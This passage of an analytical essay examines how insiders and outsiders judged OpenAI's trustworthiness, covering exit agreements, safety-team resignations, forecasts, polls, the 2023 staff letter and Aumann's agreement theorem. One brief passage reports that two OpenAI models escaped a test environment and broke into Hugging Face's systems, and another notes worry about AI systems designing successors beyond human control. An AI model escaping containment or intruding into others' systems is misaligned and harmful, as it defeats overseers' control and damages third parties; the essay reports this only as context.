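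Investors might even have welcomed the news. The computer scientist Wei Dai hoped that OpenAI would find it harder to raise money once people trusted it less. Someone replied that the company would now move faster because it had stopped constraining itself. Mowshowitz expected the two effects to roughly cancel out, because so many people already wanted to buy OpenAI equity. If so, even a public share price would have been a poor measure of trust in the company's conduct, since share prices reflect how much money investors expect to make.

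These reactions come from people who chose to post. People who were unmoved by the reports, or never read them, mostly left no record. The posts can therefore show that the revelations were news to some outsiders, but not what share of outsiders changed their minds.

### What happened to the forecasts?

The closest thing to a market price was a question on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges* asks whether OpenAI will announce by 30 June 2027 that it has solved the main technical problems of aligning AI far more capable than people, that is, making sure it does what people intend. NMorrison (2023) opened the question on 5 July 2023, the day OpenAI announced its superalignment team.

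Just after the resignations, the forecast stood at 3%, down from 5% a week earlier, a drop of about 40% in the odds. By September 2025 it had fallen to 1%, where it remained in June 2026 with 218 forecasters.

The timing suggests that forecasters learned something from the resignations, but the question is a poor measure of trust. OpenAI could behave responsibly and still fail to solve a very hard problem, and losing its two leading researchers on that problem made success less likely, whatever their reasons for leaving. Distrust could even raise the forecast, since a dishonest company might announce a solution it didn't have.

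Another market, Manifold's *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research*, had attracted 163 traders, who bet with play money. It settled at "no" on 17 May because its rules required that outcome if the team dissolved before announcing a breakthrough. The final price therefore reflects the team's dissolution and gives no information about what traders thought of the company.

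Few people made forecasts on questions closer to lab conduct. In June 2026 Metaculus listed a question on whether OpenAI would invoke the "merge and assist" clause in its charter. Its 29 forecasters gave this an 8% chance by 2031. By July 2025, only 24 traders had taken part in Manifold's *Will OpenAI publicly state that they DON'T know how to safely align*, and they gave such an admission a 23% chance. A better test would have been a question, open since 2023, on whether OpenAI was giving the superalignment team its promised share of computing power. Its price in early May 2024 would have shown how many outsiders had already guessed the answer.

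### What happened to public trust?

Polls give no sign that the revelations reduced the general public's trust. In May 2025, a year after the Vox articles, Gallup and Bentley University asked 3,007 American adults how much they trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. Three per cent answered "a lot" and 28% "some". The combined 31% was ten points higher than in 2023.

These results do not show that the revelations raised trust or had no effect. The question covers every business that uses AI, so a respondent might have been thinking of their bank. Two years is also long enough for other things to have affected trust. People who had grown used to chatbots in that time might have trusted businesses more, which could have hidden a fall in trust among those who had read about OpenAI.

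Public trust was also low before most of the later revelations. Gallup's 2024 survey report, *Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence*, found that Americans did not trust businesses to use AI responsibly. But fewer saw AI as harmful than the year before, and most expected it to do about as much good as harm.

Trust then fell in 2026, according to Gallup, when 47% of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, compared with 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024 and 36% in 2025. Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026) found that 79% of this age group didn't trust businesses to use AI. The steepest rise in Gallup's figures came between 2025 and 2026, well after the news about the exit agreements. Only a poll about OpenAI itself, taken just before and just after that news, could separate its effect from everything else people were hearing about AI.

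### The New Yorker investigation of April 2026

By the time the New Yorker published its investigation of Altman in April 2026, close followers had read two more years of reporting. Mowshowitz found its account of the attempt to remove Altman consistent with his own earlier reporting, with "a handful of new meaningful details or confirmations". He thought that Altman lied often, that this was "not news", and that everyone already knew the answer to the magazine's question of whether Altman could be trusted.

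He treated Sutskever's seventy pages of messages and the missing safety review in India as confirmations. One detail that was new to him was that Josh Kushner, an investor close to Altman, had called Mira Murati after she left OpenAI to start her own company. Kushner praised her leadership, then said he was "concerned about" her "reputation", which the magazine took as a veiled threat. Kushner's representative said this account left out context, and Altman said he hadn't known about the call.

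The article also gave Mowshowitz reason to doubt Altman's account of his own removal. Altman has said he was ready to accept the decision until other people fought back. The New Yorker described him flying home that day to set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile", and he told the magazine that his phone records showed more than twelve hours of calls a day. But the article also supported Altman's version of his falling-out with Elon Musk, which Mowshowitz thought was more accurate than Musk's.

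In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, the critic Gary Marcus said that the New Yorker investigation vindicated his earlier warnings and made the case against Altman "significantly more strongly". He had argued in the Guardian in 2024 that people shouldn't trust Altman, so the investigation can't have changed his mind much. One of his readers agreed at length, citing Karen Hao's book and others, then said they would now read the New Yorker article.

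Mowshowitz and Marcus are unusually well informed, and both had publicly taken a side. Someone who had never heard of the memos or the India test could have learned a lot from the same article. Even Mowshowitz, who had known since 2024 that OpenAI broke its promise on computing power, reacted angrily to Murati's reported remark that the promise had never been realistic. He could learn this without needing to change his opinion of OpenAI.

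### What publication adds

Publication can give outsiders a new fact, give them stronger evidence for something they suspected, or make a fact common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does too.

New facts changed people's views most in May 2024. Few outsiders seem to have known that OpenAI had threatened to take away equity people had already earned, and the news surprised even some who had guessed that secret agreements existed.

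Firmer proof can emerge within hours of a story. At 3.14 pm on 17 May, Soumith Chintala, an engineer at Meta, wrote that it was not normal to hold people's earned equity hostage. By 7.30 pm he said that several former OpenAI staff had confirmed the story to him. Vox's documents were stronger evidence still, because readers no longer had to rely on anyone's word. Such proof changes people's estimates only to the extent that they still had doubts, but it also helps them persuade others who were more doubtful.

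Common knowledge can change what people do even if it doesn't change their probability estimates. Before the Vox report, each person who signed an exit agreement knew its terms but couldn't safely ask whether former colleagues had signed the same thing. As one LessWrong reader noted, to find out they would have had to discuss their own agreements, which the agreements prohibited.

Suppose an employee is certain that the terms are unfair. If she complains, she gains 1 if enough colleagues join her and loses 3 if they don't, so she should complain only if she thinks the chance of enough joining is above 75%. While the terms are secret, she can't tell whether her colleagues have heard of them. Once a newspaper publishes the terms, she can reasonably expect support, although she has learned nothing new about the company.

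Something like this probably happened at OpenAI. The policy had lasted for years while only former staff and perhaps a few outsiders knew about it, but OpenAI dropped it within a week of the first Vox report. One LessWrong commenter thought Altman had responded so quickly because threats to their equity alarm OpenAI's staff more than anything else.

The commenter who had already written off OpenAI's safety work was still glad to have the truth "more in the open", where the company could no longer pretend. An event study of beliefs would miss this benefit, because it counts a revelation as news only if it changes somebody's estimate. Publicity helped the superalignment team less, because OpenAI had already disbanded it when Fortune reported that the team never received its promised computing power.

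## Did the insiders agree with one another?

OpenAI's insiders disagreed sharply about the company. Amodei, Sutskever, Kokotajlo, Leike and some of their colleagues lost confidence in its leaders, but in November 2023 nearly the whole staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and bring Altman back.

### The staff letter of November 2023

The board removed Altman on a Friday. About 500 employees signed the letter at the outset, and more than 700 had signed by Monday afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). By the end of Monday, 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times, *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

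The signatories threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had promised jobs to all of them. Fortune (2023) reported that they also accused the directors of failing to provide evidence against Altman and of being willing to destroy the company. Their complaint about evidence suggests that most of them did not know the facts that had persuaded the board. Sutskever had sent his seventy pages of messages to fellow directors, not to the staff. An employee who saw only a sudden, unexplained dismissal could reasonably side with Altman, and at least one signatory changed their mind when more information came out.

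Signing the letter also carried fairly little risk, because Microsoft had offered to hire staff who left. The collapse of OpenAI could have cost them much of their savings, so they had a financial reason to want Altman back, whatever they thought of his record on safety.

Two signatures show that the letter was a poor measure of trust in Altman. Murati signed it, although many of the screenshots in Sutskever's memos had come from her. Sutskever signed it too, days after voting to remove Altman. He had apologised for his part in the dismissal, and The Irish Times reported that staff had increasingly pressured him to switch sides.

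The letter could have drawn 747 signatures, 97% of the staff, even if many employees distrusted Altman. As a made-up example, suppose that a fifth of the staff, 154 people, distrusted him, and that nine in ten of them signed anyway. About 15 would have refused. If another eight people missed the letter because they were ill or on holiday, the total would still be 747.

### Aschenbrenner's refusal

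Leopold Aschenbrenner was one of the few who did not sign the letter. He agreed that the directors should resign, but objected that it did not call for an independent board to replace them. He also said in a June 2024 podcast interview that there was pressure to sign, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *OpenAI #8*.

He described what happened to him afterwards as punishment for disloyalty. He had first shared his security memo with colleagues and a few leaders, most of whom called it helpful. After a major security incident, he sent it to a couple of board members, and the human resources department gave him an official warning. By his account, the department also told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist.

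OpenAI fired him months later. According to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he said a company lawyer first asked him whether he and the superalignment team were loyal to the company, and what he did while the board was trying to remove Altman. OpenAI's official reason was that he had leaked sensitive information by sharing a planning document with outside researchers. He replied that he had removed anything confidential, and that the line OpenAI objected to, about planning for AGI by 2027–2028, matched the company's earlier public statements. He also said OpenAI told him outright that the security memo was why it fired him instead of warning him again.

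OpenAI has denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal, and nobody has published the document or a record of the interviews. His account is detailed enough for OpenAI to rebut point by point, but Mowshowitz noted that it had not done so after more than a week. The lack of a detailed rebuttal only weakly supports his account, because companies often refuse to discuss individual dismissals whether or not the former employee is right.

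Even if staff signed the letter to protect themselves, its approval figure shows that hardly anyone was prepared to oppose Altman openly. Mowshowitz went a little too far in concluding that the figure would then be meaningless. But if the few who refused to sign later came under suspicion, their colleagues had good reason to keep any doubts private. Transformer reported that many of the non-signers had left by June 2024, though some may have gone because they disliked the company's direction.

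### The review that cleared Altman

After Altman's return, a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They found that the old board had acted within its powers but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board expressed full confidence in him and returned him to the board.

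The lawyers also criticised the old directors for acting quickly, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. They attributed his dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Toner had said much the same about the directors' motives.

OpenAI's summary does not answer the more important question for outsiders, which was whether the directors had been right to distrust Altman. WilmerHale found that the directors' public statement, which accused him of not being consistently candid, accurately described their reasons for firing him, but the firm could find this without deciding whether the accusation was true. Someone can also mislead a board without doing anything serious enough to require his dismissal.

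OpenAI released only the summary of the review (OODA Loop, 2024). The New Yorker later reported that many current and former employees were shocked by how little the company had disclosed. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, Altman said he believed every director who joined after his return had received an oral briefing on the findings. A person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". Some board members said doubts about the review might require another.

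One outsider had expected this outcome, giving an 85% chance in *An OA update*, a LessWrong discussion, that OpenAI would not release the full report. The same user gave a 90% chance that Sutskever would leave or have a smaller role by the end of the year, and a 75% chance that Murati would. Both had left by then. Hardly anyone else made dated forecasts like these, which suggest that a close reader of public news could see a split among OpenAI's leaders that the review's conclusion did not mention.

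The review is some evidence in Altman's favour, since experienced lawyers with access to thousands of documents might have found something that forced the board to act. The evidence would be much stronger if outsiders could see which allegations the lawyers tested. OpenAI announced an anonymous hotline for staff along with the findings, but weeks later, in late April, it was still giving departing employees exit papers that banned criticism.

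### The case for staying

Joshua Achiam, a researcher who stayed at OpenAI, gave one of the fullest public defences of its culture in June 2024, in reply to former colleagues who had signed *A Right to Warn*. Achiam supported some protection for whistleblowers, but thought the letter would let safety staff disclose confidential information, some of which could be dangerous in itself, whenever they personally judged it necessary.

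He also disagreed with their picture of life inside the labs. He argued that staff who worried about AGI had always been free to say so in public, with their leaders' support, as long as they didn't share secrets. If people began sharing secrets, companies might trust safety researchers less and tell them less.

Achiam knew the culture at first hand, and his own freedom to discuss AI risk is evidence for his view. It is weaker evidence that staff could criticise OpenAI itself, because a company may let employees warn that AI in general is dangerous but object when they complain that it broke a promise. Mowshowitz doubted that secrecy was the only limit on what OpenAI's employees said, because they did not talk in public like people who felt free.

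Staying also gave people influence. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, told colleagues when he resigned in October 2024 that the company needed employees who cared about its mission. He also thought people usually overestimated the risk of raising concerns. Aschenbrenner's experience had been very different, but both may have described the company accurately, since a senior adviser with six years at OpenAI could probably say things that would get a newer researcher into trouble.

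OpenAI's official replies added little. Altman and Brockman answered Leike without giving any figure for his team's computing power. In August 2024 OpenAI gave Fortune almost the same statement about "rigorous debate" that it had issued in reply to *A Right to Warn*, although the complaint was different.

OpenAI continued some of the work its critics thought it had abandoned. Kokotajlo said that friends of his were still working on AGI safety there, and that some members of the superalignment team had moved to teams where they could do similar research. When Brundage left, OpenAI closed his AGI readiness team and passed some of its projects to a mission alignment team under Achiam. But Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* later reported that the company had closed that team too, moved its seven members elsewhere and made Achiam its "chief futurist". A company can do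 good safety work without a separate team, but outsiders then find it harder to check how much it is doing.

### What the leavers disagreed about

The people who left did not all make the same complaint.

| Person | Left OpenAI | Main concern | Aimed at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | April 2024 | OpenAI would not behave responsibly as it approached AGI | Mainly OpenAI |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Spring 2024 (fired) | Poor security and broken commitments | OpenAI |
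| Jan Leike | May 2024 | Products took priority over safety | OpenAI |
| Miles Brundage | October 2024 | No lab was ready for AGI, and OpenAI restricted his publications too much | All labs, apart from the restrictions |
| Steven Adler | Late 2024 | Competition was pushing every lab to move too fast | All labs |

Brundage wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI. He added that OpenAI's leaders would probably agree, and that being unready in 2024 did not mean being on course to be unready when AGI arrived. He praised the company's investment in safety and said he was leaving mainly because he would have more independence outside. Someone who trusted OpenAI completely could accept nearly all of these statements.

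Some readers suspected that his mild tone was politeness. He had written that he had already told executives and the board much of what he thought they should do, and one reader inferred that they weren't listening. OpenAI had also offered to support his future work, which gave him a reason to stay on good terms. But his tone may have reflected his opinion. When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, he had worried at first but then come around, partly because so many colleagues had raised the same concern. He seems to have seen internal disagreement as a sign of a healthy culture, while others saw the company's failure to act on it as a bad sign.

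Brundage and Kokotajlo had similar complaints about OpenAI's limits on publishing research. Brundage said the limits on what he could publish had "become too much". Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on research about AI's risks and said the company's communications and lobbying staff increasingly influenced what researchers could publish. Their agreement is more informative because they judged OpenAI so differently overall.

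Steven Adler, who had led safety work on product launches and longer-term systems, announced his departure from OpenAI in January 2025, after four years there. According to Nolan's *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (2025), he called the race to AGI "a very risky gamble" and said that no lab knew how to keep such systems working towards human goals. He argued that even a lab that wanted to be responsible would feel pressure to speed up, because others could cut corners to catch up. On the day Adler announced his departure, Altman responded to a cheap and impressive model from the Chinese company DeepSeek by saying he would bring forward some of OpenAI's releases.

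If Adler was right, replacing OpenAI's leaders might not have helped much. Competition could explain why the company released models quickly or gave computing power to products instead of the superalignment team. But it is a poor explanation for threatening people's vested equity or misreporting a lawyer's opinion to a colleague, which are stronger evidence about the people in charge. Kokotajlo and Adler could therefore both be right about different parts of the company's conduct.

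### How many people left?

In August 2024 Kokotajlo estimated that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained. Goldman (2024) reported these figures in *Exodus at OpenAI* and named eight of the people who had left. Kokotajlo described the departures as uncoordinated, with people "individually giving up".

With ordinary turnover of 15% a year, a group of 30 should lose about three people in eight months. This group lost about 14, so ordinary turnover is very unlikely to explain most of the departures. But these figures come from Kokotajlo, who chose whom to count as an AGI safety researcher. He had left in April, so he must have relied partly on what friends told him. He also said he could not speak for everyone's reasons. Some may have left because OpenAI had closed their team or another company had offered them a better job.

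By his figures, slightly more than half of the group stayed. Even if all 30 had lost confidence, they would have been a small minority of the roughly 770 people OpenAI employed in November 2023. But their job was to study the danger that the other employees were being asked to trust OpenAI to manage.

### Who leaves and who gets heard

Outsiders don't hear from a random sample of a company's staff. Worried employees are more likely to leave, so former employees tend to be more worried than the staff as a whole, and those who stay tend to be less worried. This selection effect can lead outsiders to overestimate or underestimate how worried the staff are, depending on which group they listen to.

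The table shows an imaginary group of 100 safety researchers. At the start, 40 of them are worried about how their company behaves. Sixty per cent of the worried researchers leave, compared with 20% of the others.

| Group | Worried | Not worried | Share worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at the start | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Those who stay | 16 | 48 | 25% |
| Those who leave | 24 | 12 | 67% |
| Leavers who speak publicly | 6 | 2 | 75% |
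| Leavers whom reporters quote | 5 | 1 | 83% |

Nobody in this example changes their mind. But if the company surveyed its staff before and after the departures, it would find that the share of worried researchers had fallen from 40% to 25%, and might conclude that its safety culture had improved. A newspaper reader would get the opposite impression, because five of the six former employees in the news would be critics.

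Exit contracts partly offset the effect of press coverage. Without them, perhaps 18 of the 24 worried leavers would have spoken, and 90% of the public statements would have been critical. The contracts reduce that share to 75% and leave outsiders with far fewer critics to question. Reporters then raise the share again, because they rarely cover a researcher who leaves happily for another job.

Hiring also changed the balance of opinion among insiders. OpenAI had grown to about 1,700 employees by autumn 2024, so most of its staff had joined after the attempt to remove Altman. Many of the newest recruits had read about the exit agreements and the resignations before they accepted their jobs, and people who found those reports disturbing were less likely to apply.

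The effect is weaker if worried people stay to change the company from inside, as Brundage encouraged them to do. Opinions can also change after people have sorted themselves into groups. Kokotajlo told Goldman that employees' idea of a reasonable view depends on what the majority thinks and on their incentives, so they naturally conclude that it would be good for their own company to win the race. Former employees who mainly talk to other critics can be influenced in the same way.

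Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* warned in 2024 that readers looking for shocking allegations would be disappointed. It found only one specific complaint from Kokotajlo in the New York Times report, about Microsoft's test of GPT-4, and Microsoft denied it. The criticism that the allegations lacked detail was fair at the time, but Microsoft later confirmed the test, which strengthened Kokotajlo's account.

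### What each side stood to gain

Employees who defended OpenAI usually owned equity in it and had to work with its leaders. Many critics had interests too. Amodei and Sutskever both founded rival companies, as Semafor noted in its report on their memos. Leike joined Anthropic, as did Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Todor Markov, two of the eight people Goldman named. Murati was running her own AI company when she testified about Altman in Musk's lawsuit.

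Leike's message to Altman about ChipCo deserves more weight than anything he might say about OpenAI today, because he wrote it before he had a job at a rival that could bias him. Since he left for Anthropic, which also builds frontier models, he evidently still thought that work worthwhile, so his objection was to how OpenAI was doing it.

Aschenbrenner had a different interest. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, the interview in which Aschenbrenner described his dismissal, Patel introduced him as the founder of a new investment firm with several well-known backers. By October 2025, Fortune (2025) was describing it as a $1.5 billion hedge fund. His business depended on investors believing his forecasts about AI, and a dramatic story about OpenAI brought those forecasts more attention. But he did not need OpenAI to fail, and the story had already cost him money. Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI fired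 him just before equity worth nearly a million dollars was due to vest, and that he refused to sign the exit papers in exchange for it.

Statements are most convincing when they go against the speaker's interests. Kokotajlo's criticism did, because he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who stayed at the company, wrote in 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). This is close to what Adler had said on leaving. Pachocki's statement also went against his interests, though to a lesser degree than Kokotajlo's. He was describing every lab, and a slowdown that applied to all of them would not put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

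### Did staff at other labs feel the same way?

Much less is publicly known about confidence inside other labs. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is the clearest case, but one resignation can't show how common his view was. Neel Nanda, who signed *A Right to Warn* while working at Google DeepMind, wrote that he had nothing in particular to warn about there or at Anthropic, where he had worked before. He signed because he thought any company trying to build AGI should have to earn the public's trust, and because he didn't want the letter to single out OpenAI.

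A much larger group signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that appeared on 28 July 2026. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. They were particularly concerned about AI systems designing their own successors faster than people could understand or control them. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) saved a copy of the list that day, when it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Mowshowitz counted 1,224 a day later in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and Willison gave a later total of 1,324.

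The statement did not reflect a mass loss of confidence in the signatories' own employers. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that they did not ask any company to slow down immediately, and that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they didn't want a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An OpenAI employee who signed was therefore publicly agreeing with the company, whereas the four then-current employees who had signed *A Right to Warn* two years earlier had opposed it anonymously.

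The signatories may not have been relying on private evidence either. OpenAI had just publicly disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Anthropic had 533 signatories on the saved list, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. These counts can't be used to rank the companies' staff by how worried they were, because the companies differ greatly in size and Anthropic's employees could see that their chief executive and several co-founders had signed. A petition also records only the people who heard about it, agreed with it and were willing to sign. A proper comparison would require an anonymous survey of a random sample of staff at each company, with the same question about lab conduct.

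The 70 signatories who left comments had signed the same text but disagreed about how dangerous the current pace was and whether to slow down. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the pace was dangerous yet, while his colleague Elizabeth Edwards-Appell called the industry's project "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do". At OpenAI, David Clyde was afraid of every path he could see that didn't include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Dylan Moore wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced. Few criticised their own employer, though Swante Scholz of Google worried that his company was contributing to a dangerous race.

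Critics asked why the signatories needed the government's help. "They could just stop," wrote Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The objection is stronger against the chief executives who signed than against their employees. The executives would answer with Adler's argument that a company that stopped alone would hand the lead to less careful rivals. Not every company's leaders agreed with their staff. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values".

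Leike and Achiam, who had taken opposite sides in 2024, both signed. Achiam added that he hoped any controls would not be "expansive or excessive". Coxon also signed, in July, as an Anthropic employee. Less than two months later he resigned and wrote that the company was not acting responsibly.

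## Did the groups differ in their evidence or in their starting beliefs?

The groups differed in both their evidence and their starting beliefs. Some outsiders trusted OpenAI more than its internal critics did because they hadn't seen what those critics had seen, and their opinion of the company fell when the facts came out. Other outsiders relied on the same public record and still disagreed sharply about OpenAI before May 2024, so private evidence can't explain their disagreement.

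### Three sources of difference

Two people may give a claim different probabilities because they have different evidence. For example, the superalignment team knew that OpenAI had refused its requests for computing power, and hardly anyone outside the company did. Two people may also have different priors. Someone who thinks companies rarely keep expensive promises will start with less confidence in OpenAI than someone who is impressed that a nonprofit controls it. Or they may disagree about how strongly the same evidence supports the claim, and so give it different likelihood ratios.

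Two readers in *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]* interpreted Altman's public warnings about AI differently. One had just heard him on a podcast, found him sincere, and tentatively concluded that he didn't think making AI safe was very hard. The other thought he had raised the dangers before Congress so that OpenAI could keep control of its research if the government later tried to ban or nationalise it. The podcast and the hearing were both public, so neither reader was relying on private evidence.

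A person's prior is what they believed before seeing a particular piece of evidence, and it can reflect earlier evidence. The commenter who had written off OpenAI's safety work by May 2024 had been more hopeful in 2023, so their low prior on the day of the resignations came partly from evidence they had seen over the previous year.

### One fact and three people

Suppose an insider and two outsiders are judging whether a company will behave responsibly around the time of AGI. The insider learns a fact, and a newspaper publishes it some months later. All three agree that the fact is six times as likely if the company won't behave responsibly as if it will, a ratio invented for this example.

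| Person | At the start | After the insider learns the fact | After publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Hopeful outsider | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Pessimistic outsider | 15% | 15% | 3% |

On publication, the hopeful outsider's estimate falls by 40 percentage points and the pessimist's by only 12, but the news is equally strong evidence for both because it divides each person's odds by six. The pessimist's odds fall from 15 to 85 to 2.5 to 85, which takes the probability from 15% to just under 3%.

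When the fact was published, the insider and the pessimist could both truthfully say they weren't surprised. The insider already knew it and so had no reason to update, while the pessimist had only expected it. For the missed safety pledge from the first section, the pessimist had thought a miss 79% likely, and should have risen from 15% to 60% if the company had kept its pledge.

Pessimists can use that last figure to check their own reasoning. If a kept pledge would not have changed someone's low opinion of a lab, they can consistently leave that opinion unchanged after a broken one, but then they can't cite the broken pledge as support for it.

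Just before publication, the insider and the pessimist have similar estimates, 20% and 15%. But the insider reached 20% using evidence the pessimist hadn't seen. Once that evidence is published, their estimates diverge, because the pessimist adds it to a prior much lower than the insider's. So an outsider who was saying the same things as OpenAI's internal critics in early 2024 had not necessarily worked out what those critics knew.

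### Aumann's agreement theorem

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves that if two people have the same prior and their posteriors for a claim are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal, even if the two have seen quite different evidence. Common knowledge is a demanding condition, because each person must know the other's probability, know that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. Two people meet it if they tell each other their probabilities and trust each other.

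To prove this, suppose Anna and Ben share a prior, and it is common knowledge that she puts a claim at 70% and he puts it at 40%. Anna's evidence divides the possibilities consistent with their common knowledge into groups. She would be at 70% in every group, since otherwise her figure wouldn't be common knowledge, so her average over all the groups is 70%. Ben's evidence divides the same possibilities into different groups, and by the same argument his average is 40%. But both averages are taken over the same possibilities with the same prior, so they must be equal, which contradicts the assumption that the two figures differ.

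Aumann illustrates the result with a coin of unknown bias. Anna and Ben both begin by treating every possible bias as equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. Anna gets heads, so she puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. Ben gets tails and puts it at 1/3. When they exchange these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

The exchange works because each knows that the other had one toss. If Anna had tossed the coin four times and got three heads, she would also have said 2/3, but combining her four tosses with Ben's one would give 4/7, or 57%, rather than 1/2. A probability alone doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Readers who learned in 2024 that Kokotajlo had lost confidence in OpenAI likewise couldn't tell whether his judgment came from one skipped safety review or from two years of meetings.

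Two people can know each other's probabilities for a claim and still disagree. In an example adapted from Aumann, a safety test took place in one of the four quarters of a year, each equally likely, and the claim is that it was in the first or the last. Anna knows only which half of the year it was in, and Ben knows only whether it was in the last quarter. The test was in fact in the first quarter. Anna gives the claim a probability of 1/2, as she would for either half. Ben has ruled out the last quarter, so he gives it 1/3. Each can work out the other's probability from what they know.

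Speaking aloud changes this. Ben says "a third", and Anna then says "a half", which he already knew was her estimate. But if the test had been in the third quarter, his statement would have ruled out the fourth for her, and her estimate would have dropped to zero. Because she still says "a half", Ben can rule out the third quarter and raise his own estimate to a half.

### Agreeing without sharing the evidence

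*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) showed that this kind of exchange always ends in agreement if the two people share a prior and each could have observed only finitely many things. But it can last any number of rounds, with both people repeating the same conflicting figures until they suddenly agree in the last one.

Two people who come to agree by exchanging estimates may still not reach the answer that their combined evidence supports. Suppose one employee hears what a chief executive told the board about a team's share of computing power, and another hears what he told the staff. Each figure was either 10% or 20%, and all four combinations are equally likely. Knowing only one figure, each employee puts the chance that he told both groups the same thing at 50%. They agree immediately, and repeating their estimates would give them no new information, but comparing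 the two figures would settle the question.

In the theory, cases like this depend on exact ties. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that such ties almost never occur and that one round of exchange is nearly always enough. If the first employee would say 53% after hearing the lower figure and 51% after hearing the higher one, her answer reveals which she heard. But real people are less precise, and someone who would say "about half" in both cases does not reveal which figure they heard. Agreement among OpenAI's critics would therefore not by itself mean that they had pooled everything they knew.

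Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Rational Dialogues*, proved that almost any finite sequence of stated probabilities could come from two perfectly rational people with a common prior. In one of their examples, the two agree on 1/4 for four statements in a row and then jump to 3/4. In another, an expert repeats 3/4 while the other person answers 1/4 twice before giving in. The only exception is a dialogue in which one person claims complete certainty and the other disagrees. So a short argument in which neither side moves doesn't prove that either is unreasonable, or that they started from different priors.

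### Why the theorem didn't apply to OpenAI

OpenAI's staff and the public didn't start from the same beliefs or talk openly with each other. Even the outsiders had different starting beliefs. In early 2024, one forum user trusted OpenAI almost completely, while the commenter on the resignations thought its safety commitments were for show. They may have read different articles, but that alone is very unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

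John Harsanyi argued that people who had always had exactly the same information would have no rational basis for different probabilities. On his view, rational people's priors differ only because their earlier evidence did. Aumann thought his own theorem might count against this, because people who respect each other's opinions still disagree heartily. He added that they might disagree because they suspect each other of bias, and passed on a suggestion by the psychologist Amos Tversky that people disregard information that is unpleasant or doesn't fit what they already think. Bad news about OpenAI was unpleasant for staff with savings in its equity, and good news didn't fit what its long-standing critics already thought, so both groups had reason to ignore some of the evidence.

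*Public Disagreement*, a 2012 economics paper, starts from the observation that social groups often hold widely divergent beliefs even when everybody knows about the disagreement, which is hard to reconcile with a common prior.

The lack of open exchange is easier to document. Most people who left OpenAI had agreed not to criticise it, and those who stayed had reason to worry about their jobs. Even those who spoke openly didn't give a probability that the company would behave responsibly.

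People can share opinions without revealing secrets. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, quoted by Econlib, call a person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows". Confidentiality agreements stopped former staff from sharing their evidence, but a statement such as "I now put it at 20%" would have revealed no trade secret. The ban on criticism blocked such statements too. It therefore harmed outsiders' understanding more than its wording suggests, because these opinions were the one kind of information that confidentiality rules might have allowed.

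*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that whatever prevents people from sharing data can also prevent their honest estimates from becoming common knowledge. It also calls the assumption of identical priors problematic in practical disagreements. If priors differ, an outsider who hears an insider give a 20% chance that a lab will behave responsibly can't tell whether the insider started at 60% and saw something alarming or was always at 20%. Kokotajlo's remark that he had joined with "substantial hope" gave outsiders some idea of how far he had moved.

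So the theorem doesn't show that either group was irrational in early 2024. An insider at 20% and an outsider at 60% could both have been reasoning correctly.

### The convergence test

Publication takes away one of the three sources of difference, and this makes it possible to test which of them was at work. Measure the gap between an insider and an outsider by dividing the insider's odds by the outsider's, so that 1 means they agree. Bayes' theorem then gives:

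gap before publication = (insider's prior odds ÷ outsider's prior odds) × insider's likelihood ratio

gap after publication = (insider's prior odds ÷ outsider's prior odds) × (insider's likelihood ratio ÷ outsider's likelihood ratio)

If both groups know a fact and interpret it the same way, their likelihood ratios cancel, and only the difference in their priors remains. If the gap between them came entirely from private evidence, it closes completely once they share that evidence.

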